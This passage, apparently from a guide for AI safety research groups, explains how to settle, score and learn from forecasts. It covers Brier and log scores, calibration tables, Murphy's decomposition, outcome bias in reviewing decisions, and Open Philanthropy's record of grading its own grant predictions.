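Also in March 2025, Amodei said he expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. That autumn, after the six months had passed, he told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, that the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei answered that it was true of many teams, but not uniformly.

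Greenblatt disputed this in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. The answer depends heavily on what one counts, and he thought the natural choice was merged code, meaning code that programmers add to a shared codebase. When journalists at The Information asked Claude itself, it gave the forecast an F.

| What counts as "the code" | Share written by AI in autumn 2025 | Where the estimate comes from |
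|---|---|---|
| Code in actual use, everywhere | 20% to 25% | Claude's answer to The Information |
| All code, everywhere | About 40% | Claude's answer to The Information |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% | Redwood Research |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that people run once | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Redwood Research |
| Merged code in a minority of Anthropic's teams | About 90% | Redwood Research |

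Amodei was right only if one counts throwaway scripts or picks out certain teams, and few listeners would have understood him that way. On the more natural readings he was wrong about the date, but perhaps not by much. Greenblatt guessed that the prediction would come true nine to fifteen months after Amodei made it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, announced in January 2026 that he hadn't written any code himself for more than two months. Cherny is one engineer, but Anthropic stated in its prospectus that Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, a year after Amodei's six months ran out.

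Even this figure is hard to use, because Anthropic didn't define a "contribution" and acknowledged that no outsider had verified several of its internal figures, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports Anthropic's statement that the daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. If people still wrote a tenth of that, each engineer would be writing more than 4.5 times the 2024 average by hand. Yet Anthropic described its engineers as writing less code line by line. So either Claude's share is well above 90%, or the two figures count different things.

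The share of code that AI writes is also a poor indicator of how close powerful AI is. In autumn 2025 Claude probably wrote most of Anthropic's merged code, but employees estimated that it made them only 20% to 40% faster. AI can easily produce a lot of code that nobody would otherwise have bothered to write. In January 2026 Amodei repeated a prediction closer to what people care about, that AI would replace the work of software engineers within a year (Fortune, 2026). Whether that comes true may depend on whether directing and reviewing AI counts as the work of a software engineer.

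### Who settles the question

Amodei had an interest in his forecast coming true. But Greenblatt had predicted that it wouldn't, and he chose his definition after the deadline, relying partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees. His case is persuasive, but he wasn't a neutral judge either. Funders who grade their own grant forecasts have a similar conflict of interest. It's better to choose a judge with no stake in the answer when writing the prediction, and have them agree then to the rule for settling it. If the sprint group can't find an outsider, it could ask its most and least confident members to settle the question together.

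Muehlhauser suggests that a vague forecast can still be judged true or false if every reasonable reading gives the same answer. To test this, two people can judge the outcome separately and then compare answers. If they disagree and the rule for settling the prediction doesn't help, the group should mark the prediction as ambiguous and score it both ways. They shouldn't reword it at that point, because everyone already knows which version would make them look better.

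A void prediction is one that the group can no longer settle, for example because its condition never came about or companies have stopped publishing system cards. The group should write down in advance what would make a prediction void, because otherwise it may be tempted to void the ones it is about to miss. It should also report how many it voided, since a score based on fourteen predictions means much less if the group wrote twenty and voided six that were going badly.

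Language models can help settle predictions, but they may interpret a forecast differently from a human judge. When Claude gave Amodei's forecast an F, it took the forecast to mean code everywhere, while Greenblatt took it to mean code at Anthropic. Both concluded that Amodei was wrong, but for another forecast the choice of reading could easily have changed the grade. A model therefore needs the settling rule and the permitted sources, as a human judge would. The sprint group could also test the model first on questions that people have already settled, to see how often its answers match theirs.

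A language model is probably most useful for searching. It can go through hundreds of pages of system cards and quote any passage that mentions the group's evaluations, and a person can check the quotation in a minute. If it finds nothing, someone should still search for the name of the evaluations by hand, because missing a passage would mean recording a success as a failure.

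## Scoring the predictions and knowing when there are enough

Once the outside judge has settled a prediction, the group can calculate the squared gap for its Brier score, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The group gave a 90% chance that a first version of its evaluations would be ready by 15 January 2027. If it is ready by then, the group scores (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01, and if it's late, (0 − 0.9)², or 0.81.

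The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, with the sign reversed so that lower is better, as with the Brier score. The group would score 0.11 if the first version was ready (−ln 0.9) and 2.30 if it was late (−ln 0.1).

### Why both scores reward honest probabilities

Glenn Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, where people had argued for decades about how to grade forecasts. Brier (1950) pointed out in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect one's score than to predict the weather. Forecasters could then do well by "playing the system". He wanted a score that gave them no reason to write anything except what they believed.

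Suppose a member of the group believes that an event has a 60% chance of happening and is deciding what probability, x, to write down. The penalty will be (1 − x)² if the event happens and x² if it doesn't, so the member's expected penalty is 0.6(1 − x)² + 0.4x², which simplifies to (x − 0.6)² + 0.24. The 0.24 is fixed, and the other term is zero only when x is 0.6. Writing 65% would raise the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.2425. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007) works through the same example.

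For the log score, the expected penalty is −0.6 ln x − 0.4 ln(1 − x). This is lowest where 0.6 ÷ x equals 0.4 ÷ (1 − x), so x is again 0.6. The same argument works for any other belief, and statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

Some rules that sound fair don't reward honest forecasts. Suppose the group awarded points equal to the probability that a member had given to whatever happened, a rule that *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes as improper. Someone who believed 60% would expect 0.52 points (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4) for writing 60% but 0.6 points for writing 100%, so members would learn to exaggerate. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% doesn't work well either. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, such a count can't distinguish between forecasts on the same side, so 51% and 99% get the same score.

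### The cost of a confident miss

The two scores differ most when someone is nearly certain and wrong.

| Probability given to an event that did not happen | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

Raising a forecast from 90% to 99.9% adds less than 0.2 to the Brier penalty for a miss, but it triples the log penalty. The log score is therefore the better choice when the difference between low and extremely low probabilities matters. A group might plan differently if the chance of a serious accident were 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000, but the two forecasts would get almost the same Brier score if the accident happened. According to *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021), the Brier score may suit tasks in which overconfidence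 is less dangerous.

The log score also favours cautious forecasts, as *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) notes. If an event has an 80% chance, forecasts of 70% and 90% have the same expected Brier score, 0.17, but the 70% forecast has the better (lower) expected log score, 0.526 against 0.545.

A single bad miss can swamp the rest of the record under the log score, even though its heavy penalties seem ideal for an overconfident group. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) warns that people may overreact after a few very heavy losses. The mathematics department at York runs prediction tournaments for football World Cups and switched to log scores after 2014. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, reports that some players then put 100% on a result towards the end and finished on minus infinity. A small group should probably use the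 Brier score as its main measure and the log score to check its most extreme forecasts. It should avoid forecasts of 0% or 100% under either score.

A Brier score can be compared directly with a published one only if both use the same scale. Brier's original formula adds the squared gaps for the event happening and for it not happening. For yes-or-no questions this doubles every score, so the worst possible score is 2 and always saying 50% scores 0.5. Research on the IARPA tournaments often uses this 0-to-2 scale. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, by Mellers, Stone and colleagues, gives a score of 0.125 to a forecaster who puts 75% on something that happens, which is 0.0625 on the 0-to-1 scale.

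Even specialists mix up the two scales. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) uses the longer formula for a 60% forecast but gives the scores as 0.16 if it's right and 0.36 if it's wrong. Those scores are on the shorter scale, and the longer formula gives 0.32 and 0.72. A group that scored 0.22 on the shorter scale might think it had easily beaten a tournament average of 0.40 on the longer one, but its score on the longer scale would be 0.44, slightly worse than the tournament's.

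### A ledger of 30 predictions

Suppose that by early 2029 the group has settled 30 predictions, each with a stated probability of 90%, 60% or 20%. A calibration table sorts them by probability and shows how many came true at each level.

| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true | Share true | Squared gap between share true and stated probability | Squared gap between share true and overall share (47%) |
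|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.040 | 0.054 |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 20% | 0 | 0.071 |
| Average | | | | 0.017 | 0.042 |

In the 90% row, seven predictions score 0.01 each and three score 0.81, for a total of 2.5. The other rows add 2.6 and 1.6. Dividing the sum, 6.7, by 30 gives a Brier score of 0.223. This is better than the 0.25 the group would have got by always saying 50%, but it doesn't show what the group did well or badly.

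In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each row's stated probability and the share of its predictions that came true, here 0.017. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each row's share and the overall share, here 0.042. Both averages give more weight to rows with more predictions. Base-rate uncertainty is the overall share that came true multiplied by the share that didn't. In the ledger, 14 of the 30 predictions came true, which gives 0.467 × 0.533, or 0.249. The score is 0.017 − 0.042 + 0.249 = 0.223, with the last digit off by one because the parts are rounded. Murphy called the three parts reliability, resolution and uncertainty, though "reliability" is a confusing name because zero is the best possible value.

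Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* sets out a more intuitive way to read the same numbers. The group would have scored 0.249 if it had said 47% every time, and 0.207 if it had kept its three rows but given each one the share that actually came true (70%, 50% and 20%). The difference of 0.042 is the value of being able to sort the predictions. The group actually scored 0.223, so it lost 0.017 of that value by attaching the wrong probabilities to its rows.

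Miscalibration measures how much the group could have improved its score just by changing its probabilities, which in this ledger isn't much. The discrimination term is more useful when the group looks at the rows behind it. The predictions at 20% came true much less often than the others, so the group can recognise unlikely events. But events it put at 90% happened 70% of the time, and events it put at 60% happened 50% of the time. The group would need to learn more about the events to separate these two kinds better, and lowering all its probabilities wouldn't help. Base-rate uncertainty depends on the questions, so the group deserves neither credit nor blame for it.

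Brier's paper includes an early calibration table, based on 85 forecasts of rain. It rained only half the time when the forecaster gave a chance of 80% or more, and 7% of the time when the forecaster gave less than 20%. The forecaster could clearly tell wet days from dry ones, but gave probabilities that were too high. Brier mentions that some of the early criticism of his score came from forecasters' disillusionment at finding how rarely they could predict rain with much confidence.

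The log score depends heavily on the top row. The group's average is 0.660, slightly better than the 0.693 it would get by always saying 50%. If it had said 99% for its ten most confident predictions and the same seven had come true, its Brier score would be 0.238, still better than 0.25, but its log score would be 0.868, much worse than 0.693.

### Does the 90% row prove overconfidence?

Seven of the ten predictions at 90% came true, which is weak evidence of overconfidence. If each had a 90% chance and they were independent, seven or fewer would come true about 7% of the time. The same proportion is stronger evidence in a larger sample. A calibrated forecaster would get 14 or fewer right out of 20 about 1% of the time, and 21 or fewer out of 30 about 0.2% of the time.

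The group also picked out this row because it looked worst. If all three rows were perfectly calibrated, at least one would still look this overconfident about 15% of the time.

The miscalibration term has a similar problem, because luck alone pushes it above zero. A perfectly calibrated forecaster with three rows of ten at these probabilities would, on average, show a miscalibration of about 0.016, and the group's figure was 0.017. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains that statisticians can reduce this bias but never remove it completely.

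A small sample can also hide overconfidence. Suppose events the group rates at 90% happen only 70% of the time. In a sample of ten, there is still about a 15% chance that nine or ten will happen and the group will conclude that nothing is wrong.

The group's conclusion should depend partly on what it believed before. A result of seven out of ten is about 4.6 times as likely if the real rate is 70% as it is if the real rate is 90%. If the group had thought the two rates equally plausible, it should now be about 82% sure that the lower one is right. Treating them as equally plausible may be a fair starting point, since people without training tend to be overconfident. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes how Open Philanthropy draws a range around each row, assuming at the start that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. For seven out of ten, that method gives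 a 90% chance that the real rate lies between about 44% and 86%, a range that just excludes the 90% the group claimed.

The row doesn't prove overconfidence, but it's a good enough reason for the group to change its estimates. It could start writing 80% where it would have written 90%. This does little harm if the group was already calibrated, and it can use the next ten or twenty predictions to decide whether to go lower.

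### Many predictions that rest on one timeline

All these calculations assume the predictions are independent, but an AI safety group's predictions rarely are. If AI progress slows sharply, several capability forecasts will fail together. Companies may also lose interest in new evaluations, and then the impact forecasts would fail too.

Suppose the group makes 30 predictions at 90%, and all of them depend partly on whether AI progress stays fast, which has an 80% chance. If it does, each prediction has a 98% chance of coming true. If it doesn't, each has a 58% chance. The overall chance for each prediction is 90% (0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.58), so the group is perfectly calibrated. Yet there is about a 19% chance that 21 or fewer of the 30 will come true, compared with 0.2% if the predictions were independent. With only ten such predictions, the chance of seven or fewer would be about 17%. In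 this example, tripling the number of predictions tells the group almost nothing more about its calibration, because the results still depend mostly on whether AI progress slows.

The same dependence can make a reckless forecaster look skilled. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone in 2023 who has to answer many questions about US politics in 2025 and thinks the 2024 presidential election is a toss-up. An honest forecaster would allow for both results in every answer, while a gambler could pick a winner and answer as if that result were certain. The gambler would fail completely half the time but do extremely well the other half, and so would be much more likely than the honest forecaster to rank first.

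Paleka and colleagues were writing about AI systems that make forecasts, but the problem is just as serious for people with strong views on timelines. If AI progress is very fast for two years, the most alarmed member of the group may have the best score on 20 questions, while the most sceptical member may have it if progress is slow. Either way, the group has mainly learned who was right about how fast AI would progress, so it should be careful about putting that person in charge of predicting everything else.

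It helps to note what each prediction depends on, and then count the separate dependencies. Of the sprint group's five original predictions, two are about AI research, two are about the same project's schedule, and the last depends on that schedule too, so the five are probably worth two or three independent predictions. The group can get more evidence by forecasting unrelated matters, such as hiring, fundraising and other teams' projects. Paleka and colleagues also recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, each starting from a new date. If a group makes thirty predictions in one anxious week in October 2026, all of them will reflect its mood and assumptions that week.

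### What to compare the score with

Comparing a forecaster's record with a simple rule can show that the share of correct forecasts is the wrong measure of skill. In 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experiment in predicting tornadoes, in which he was right 96.6% of the time. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts how, within two months, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley's forecasts still had some value. Tornadoes occurred in only 51 of the 2,803 cases, but they occurred in 28 of the 100 cases where he predicted one.

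For the ledger, the simplest baseline is to give every prediction a 47% probability, the share that came true overall. That scores 0.249, and the group's 0.223 is about 10% better. The comparison is slightly unfair to the group, since nobody knew that share in advance. The baseline is still a low standard, but people often fail to beat similar ones. Mellers, Stone and colleagues recall that the political experts in Tetlock's study often struggled to beat simple statistical models, or even chance.

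Two other baselines are more informative for forecasts about AI. One is "no change", which assumes that next year will look like this year. The other assumes that the current trend will continue, so if some measure of AI ability has doubled every six months, it will be four times as high in a year. "No change" is a reasonable baseline for predicting whether governments will pass a new law, but it's too weak for a quantity that has risen steadily for years, since anyone who knows about the rise can beat it.

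Siegert shows how much the choice of baseline can matter, using forecasts of average summer temperatures in Europe, which rose over the period. The forecasts scored 0.14 on a measure that works for ranges, where lower is again better. A baseline built from all the years scored 0.22, while one that predicted each summer from the previous one scored 0.18. Using the better baseline cut the forecasts' apparent advantage roughly in half.

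The group should write down the baseline's probability next to its own when it makes the prediction, because it's easy to find a weak baseline later. It can estimate the baseline's probability from how far the measure has strayed from its trend in the past. If the baseline keeps scoring better than the group, the group should use the baseline. MacKay recommends that football forecasters whose adjustments make their forecasts worse simply state the historical frequency.

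### How a score can mislead

Adding easy questions can improve a Brier score without any improvement in skill. If the group added 30 near-certain predictions at 99%, such as that a large company will still exist next month, and all of them came true, its score would fall from 0.223 to 0.112. The score of a baseline that always forecasts the overall share of predictions that came true would fall only to 0.196, so the group's lead over it would appear to grow from 10% to 43%. A baseline that gave each easy question its own high probability would remove most of this false gain.

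If the group had said 50% for every prediction in the ledger, its miscalibration would have fallen from 0.017 to 0.001, but its discrimination would have fallen to zero and its Brier score would have risen to 0.25. So a group that praises its members only for calibration gives them a reason to hedge towards 50%.

Paleka and colleagues give a similar example with 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. Another gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecast is worse calibrated, since 20% of the favourites won rather than 10%, but it's far more useful. It also has the better Brier score, which is a good reason to look at the whole score as well as the calibration table.

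A strictly proper score rewards honesty only if forecasters want the best expected score. A forecaster who wants to win a prize may do better by taking risks, or by avoiding them if already ahead. MacKay won the first York tournament after making his last few forecasts more cautious than he believed they should be, to protect his lead. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) reports that prizes for the top few places in tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus encouraged people to distort their probabilities and keep information to themselves. A group that wants its members to share what they know should probably not give a prize.

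**Unscored predictions.** Suppose the three misses in the 90% row were all projects that had overrun, and the group left them out because the work was "still under way". The row would show seven successes out of seven, and the Brier score would fall from 0.223 to 0.158. This can happen without dishonesty, because late projects take longer to assess. If a prediction has a deadline, the group should settle it then. Open Philanthropy also had many overdue predictions, and Prieto cautions that they may not be typical of the rest.

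**Wrongly settled predictions.** A judge's mistake can change the average log score a lot. If the group gives 99.9% to something that happens and the judge records that it didn't, that error alone adds about 0.23 to the average over 30 predictions. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for questions settled by an AI search tool. Checking every large miss a second time is worthwhile, as long as the group also checks some of its large successes.

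MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments with different events. Base rates alone can decide the result. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 even-chance questions and 50 questions about rare events, each with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% on the other questions scores 0.125. Another who has no special knowledge of the rare events but does moderately better than 50% guesses on the even-chance questions scores about 0.1, and lower is better. A colleague who mostly forecasts rare disasters and one who mostly forecasts project deadlines should therefore not compare their average scores.

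Even when people answer the same questions, it takes many questions to show who forecasts better. MacKay calculates that a forecaster who is always ten percentage points off on even-chance events still has a 16% chance of beating someone who knows the true probabilities over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. He won the York tournament by 0.002 over 64 matches and attributes that margin to luck. If two members of the sprint group give probabilities that typically differ by 20 percentage points, their average scores on 30 shared predictions would need to differ by more than about 0.07 to be convincing, and by more than that if many of the predictions depend on the same timeline.

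## Reviewing the decision apart from its result

A good Brier score shows that a group's probabilities were accurate, but the group may still have chosen badly. Suppose the sprint group was right that a system card had a 30% chance of including its work if it ran the sprint, and a 10% chance if it stayed with interpretability. If starting with the three-person pilot would have given it a 25% chance for much less effort, the sprint was probably a poor choice. The score wouldn't show this, because nobody forecast the pilot's chances.

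A good choice can turn out badly. If one plan has an 80% chance of working and another that costs the same has a 40% chance, the group should take the first, even though it will fail one time in five. If the plans' outcomes are independent, there is an 8% chance (0.2 × 0.4) that the chosen plan fails and the rejected one would have worked. A group that judged the decision by its result would then conclude that it had chosen wrongly.

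### How results affect judgements of a decision

*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments on whether people judge a decision by its result even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

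Each student saw both versions, spaced apart in the questionnaire. Many remembered their first answer and repeated it, which probably made the effect look smaller. The researchers asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count. Seven said it should not, but those seven also showed the bias.

A death may draw attention to the arguments against operating. Baron and Hershey found some signs of this, but not enough to explain the whole effect. In another experiment, people expected physicians to be less competent in future after a bad result, by about 3 points on a 100-point scale, although the physicians had only made the decision and other staff had carried out the procedure.

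People even took account of what would have happened under the option not chosen. Forty people rated a man who could choose between $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, they gave him 7.5 for gambling and winning and −6.5 for gambling and losing. If he took the $200, they gave him 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. A research group could make the same mistake by judging its decision to reject a plan more harshly after another team succeeds with that plan.

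In the last experiment, people trusted a lucky decision-maker more than one who had reasoned better. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students whether they would let another student choose between two decks of cards for both of them, with $20 each for a red card. One deck was half red, and nobody knew the mix in the other. In one version, the other student drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching makes more sense after a black card, because a red card suggests that the unknown deck has many red cards. Yet after two wins, 13 people became more willing to let the other student decide and one became less willing. After two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

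Poker players call this mistake "resulting", a term that Annie Duke, a former professional player, introduced to a wider audience.

The original medical experiment was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated its heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one result. Those who saw a success rated the decision to operate at 1.78 on average, and those who saw a failure rated it at 0.68. Unlike the original students, most seemed to think the outcome should count, but even the few who thought it shouldn't were biased by it.

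How people judge their own decisions matters most for a journal, but Baron and Hershey didn't test this. The best evidence comes from Swiss driving tests. *Outcome bias in self-evaluations* (Meier, Flepp and colleagues, 2022) found that learners who narrowly passed the theory exam were less likely to pass the practical exam months later than those who had narrowly failed it. The researchers suggest that those who passed prepared less well afterwards, perhaps because they took a lucky pass as proof that they had studied enough. But the learners who failed also had to study the theory again, which alone might have helped them.

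Results can still be useful evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that if a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reason to suspect bad reasoning. A journal entry reduces the need for this inference, because the reviewer can read what the group knew. Results also help people estimate the chances in similar decisions later.

### The review in order

The group rereads the entry before anyone discusses the result, because even people who believed that outcomes shouldn't count were biased by them. Aiyer and colleagues cite work by Sezer and others, who reduced outcome bias by drawing people's attention to the decision-makers' intentions before asking them to judge. In a small group everyone already knows how the project went, so it may help to ask an outsider who doesn't know to grade the reasoning in the entry.

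The judge then settles the predictions under the rules the group agreed in advance. It's better to do this before the discussion, when nobody has yet argued, for example, that the project was only technically late.

Using the entry and the settled predictions, the members ask which of the listed beliefs were wrong and what available information they ignored. This includes anything they could have found out with a phone call, but not an AI model that came out a month after the decision. They then ask whether any rejected option looks better given what they knew at the time. If an option looks better only because of later events, that is no reason to criticise the choice, although it may be a reason to act differently now.

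The group decides what to change only after that. It should review its successes the same way as its failures. Baron and Hershey remark that we don't usually set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turned out well, so the mistakes behind lucky results tend to go uncorrected. Some funders, including the charity evaluator GiveWell, do routinely review their grants.

### The sprint, fifteen months later

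Suppose the sprint group holds its review on 14 January 2028. A company had agreed by the deadline to try the tests, but the first version was ready six weeks late, on 26 February 2027. The group finished the full set on 20 August, after ten and a half months instead of six. In November one of the five companies published a system card that included a result from the evaluations. No AI system had completed a month-long research project by the end of June.

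The members are delighted, and several want to record the sprint as a good decision, but the group's settled predictions were inaccurate. It had put the chances of meeting the two deadlines at 90% and 85%, and missed both. It had put the chance of getting a system card at only 30%, and got one.

Two of the group's beliefs were wrong. It thought six months would be enough, but it could have seen from its own record that this was too short. It also assumed that late tests would be useless, but a company used them. The group couldn't have known that for certain in October 2026, though it could have asked the companies when they needed the tests.

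The entry also shows that the group broke its own rule for cutting the sprint back. The first version was more than four weeks late, but the group kept all ten people on the work. The group may have had a good reason, such as strong interest from the company, but nobody wrote one down. If the company had lost interest, the members would probably now regard breaking the rule as their worst mistake.

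Even after the success in November, the pilot still looks like the better choice given what the group knew at the time. The group had little experience of building evaluations, and a month's trial would have shown how slow the work was before all ten had committed to it. Splitting the team is harder to judge. It looks attractive now because lateness turned out not to matter much, but the group didn't know that when it chose.

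The group can respond in four ways, depending on what went wrong.

| Possible change | When it makes sense | What the sprint group might do |
|---|---|---|
| Shade future probabilities | Forecasts of one kind keep missing in the same direction, and nobody can find a more specific cause | Wait. Both misses came from the same delay, and lowering every forecast would have made the 30% worse. |
| Use another base rate | The group started from the wrong comparison, or from none | Start from its own record. All three projects ran late, so Laplace's rule gives the next one a 20% chance of finishing on time. |
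| Consider more options | The group missed a better option or dismissed it without an estimate | Estimate the cost and likely results of a pilot before committing more than three months of work. |
| Reverse the decision | Another course looks better from today | Compare going back to interpretability with continuing the evaluations. |

The last row is separate from the verdict on the original choice, because a group may be right to continue or to stop whether or not it still defends how it chose. Because AI systems missed the June milestone, the group has cut its forecast of full automation by the end of 2028 from 70% to about 44%, as it had said it would. This makes the old programme more attractive than it seemed in 2026. But after a 15-month break, the programme's main results would arrive around autumn 2030, and a company is now using the evaluations. Sending half the team back may be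 reasonable, and the group should write a new entry for that decision.

### Judging people by process or by results

An organisation also has to decide how to treat the people who made the choice. It can hold them accountable for how they worked and reasoned (process accountability) or for what they achieved (outcome accountability).

Judging people only by outcomes can be unfair when luck matters a lot. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes how critics blame intelligence agencies for both false alarms and missed threats, even when nobody could have predicted the events. An AI safety group might similarly be attacked for false alarms one year and complacency the next. In three experiments reported in *Good decision vs. good results* (König-Kersting, Pollmann and colleagues, 2021), the financial rewards people gave to an agent who invested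 for them depended strongly on the random result.

Psychologists have long tended to favour process accountability, which means holding people accountable for how they decide rather than for the result. But Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed when accountability reduces people's errors, when it does nothing and when it makes them worse. Much depends on whether people know their audience's views. According to the model in *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989), people who know those views, and have no commitments of their own, drift towards them. If they don't know the views, they think more flexibly and criticise their own ideas in advance. Once they feel committed to a position, they tend to defend it. So a group would do well to name its reviewer before it decides, and to choose someone whose opinion of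 the plan it can't guess.

Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, report laboratory studies in which process accountability made people's probability estimates better calibrated and made them less likely to keep spending on failing projects. But they doubt that these results carry over to organisations. The participants usually didn't know which procedures the evaluators preferred, so they had to think broadly, whereas employees generally do know and can follow those procedures without thinking broadly. The experimenters may also have treated people in the process condition with more respect, for example by interviewing them about their reasoning.

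A much longer experiment favoured judging people on outcomes. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) studied 1,850 volunteers in a ten-month IARPA tournament with 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All had the same training, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy, on process, or on both equally. Half of the process score came from behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating forecasts often and linking to sources, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of written explanations.

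When the researchers averaged the forecasts in each condition, the forecasters judged on accuracy scored 0.277 on the 0-to-2 Brier scale, those judged on both accuracy and process scored 0.297, and those judged on process scored 0.330. The gap between accuracy and process grew over the season. The differences between conditions were smaller when forecasters were scored individually, and those judged on both did about as well as those judged on accuracy alone.

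Process accountability did help people share what they knew. Readers changed their own forecasts in response to 10.6% of the explanations written under process accountability, compared with 8.2% of those written under outcome accountability. These changes were equally helpful in both conditions and improved accuracy 85% of the time overall.

This is good evidence for holding forecasters accountable for their scores, but weaker evidence about strategic decisions. The volunteers learned the result of about three questions a month, while a small group might make four major decisions a year and wait several years to learn how some of them turned out. Chang and colleagues leave open whether their findings would hold with less feedback. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a thesis that Tetlock supervised, found that accountability generally didn't help, and sometimes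 did harm, on tasks that were highly random or politically charged, and AI strategy is probably both.

A sensible compromise is to judge forecasts by their accuracy, since even a small group can collect dozens of them, and to judge each major decision by its journal entry.

The usual objection to process reviews is that they let people excuse failure. Patil and colleagues describe the worry that employees will follow accepted procedures, get poor results and claim they did all they could. An AI safety group could fill in every field of its journal and still blame each failure on unexpected events. People may also accept this excuse selectively. In a study that Patil and colleagues describe, managers wanted to judge people by results mainly when they distrusted those people. Liberals tended to be strict with corporate personnel managers, and conservatives with public school teachers.

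Defenders of process accountability reply that judging by results alone rewards and punishes people for luck. A journal gives these defenders a better answer, because the group wrote down its reasons and conditions before it knew the result. Even though the sprint group's project succeeded, the group can't claim to have followed a careful process, because the entry shows that it ignored its own rule for cutting back.

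Bad luck is a poor explanation for repeated failures. If a group gives each of ten independent decisions a 70% chance of success and seven fail, the chance of a result that bad or worse is only about 1%. The group should then doubt its process, even if every review found the reasoning sound. But a group that makes four such decisions a year would need two and a half years to make ten, and longer to learn the results.

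## What funders found when they graded their own grant forecasts

Large grant-makers can gather evidence about their forecasts much faster than a small group can, because they make many grants and can attach several forecasts to each. Two of them, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and GiveWell, have published results. Open Philanthropy funds work on global health, farm animal welfare and the risks of advanced AI, among other causes. GiveWell looks for programmes in poor countries that save or improve lives at low cost.

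### From the grant write-up to the calibration chart

When an Open Philanthropy employee recommends a grant, they write up the case for it and their reservations. The write-up has an optional section with a table for predictions. The employee fills in a probability, an event and a date, and leaves two columns empty for the eventual score and any caveats about it.

In Prieto's examples, investigators estimated a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by the start of 2018, a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years, and an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. An outsider could check the forecast about European staff, but the second forecast depends on one person's opinion, and an investigator who predicts a renewal will probably have a say in it.

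Once Open Philanthropy approves the grant, the predictions go into a database. The investigator marks each one true, false or not assessed, usually while preparing to renew the grant, or when the prediction comes due if there is no renewal. The database then generates a calibration chart for each investigator and each team. In *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, a talk at a Global Priorities Institute workshop, Prieto (2022) showed a sample table that included a prediction, made at 40%, that the institute would run a workshop on forecasting existential risks. He had marked it true because he was speaking at that workshop.

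### The 2022 results

By 16 March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and the staff had marked 382 true and 361 false. The table's counts come from a footnote to Prieto's post. A forecast on the boundary between two rows goes in the row with the lower probabilities, so exactly 30% is in the 20–30% row.

| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true | Share true |
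|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 5 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 10 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 20 | 27% |
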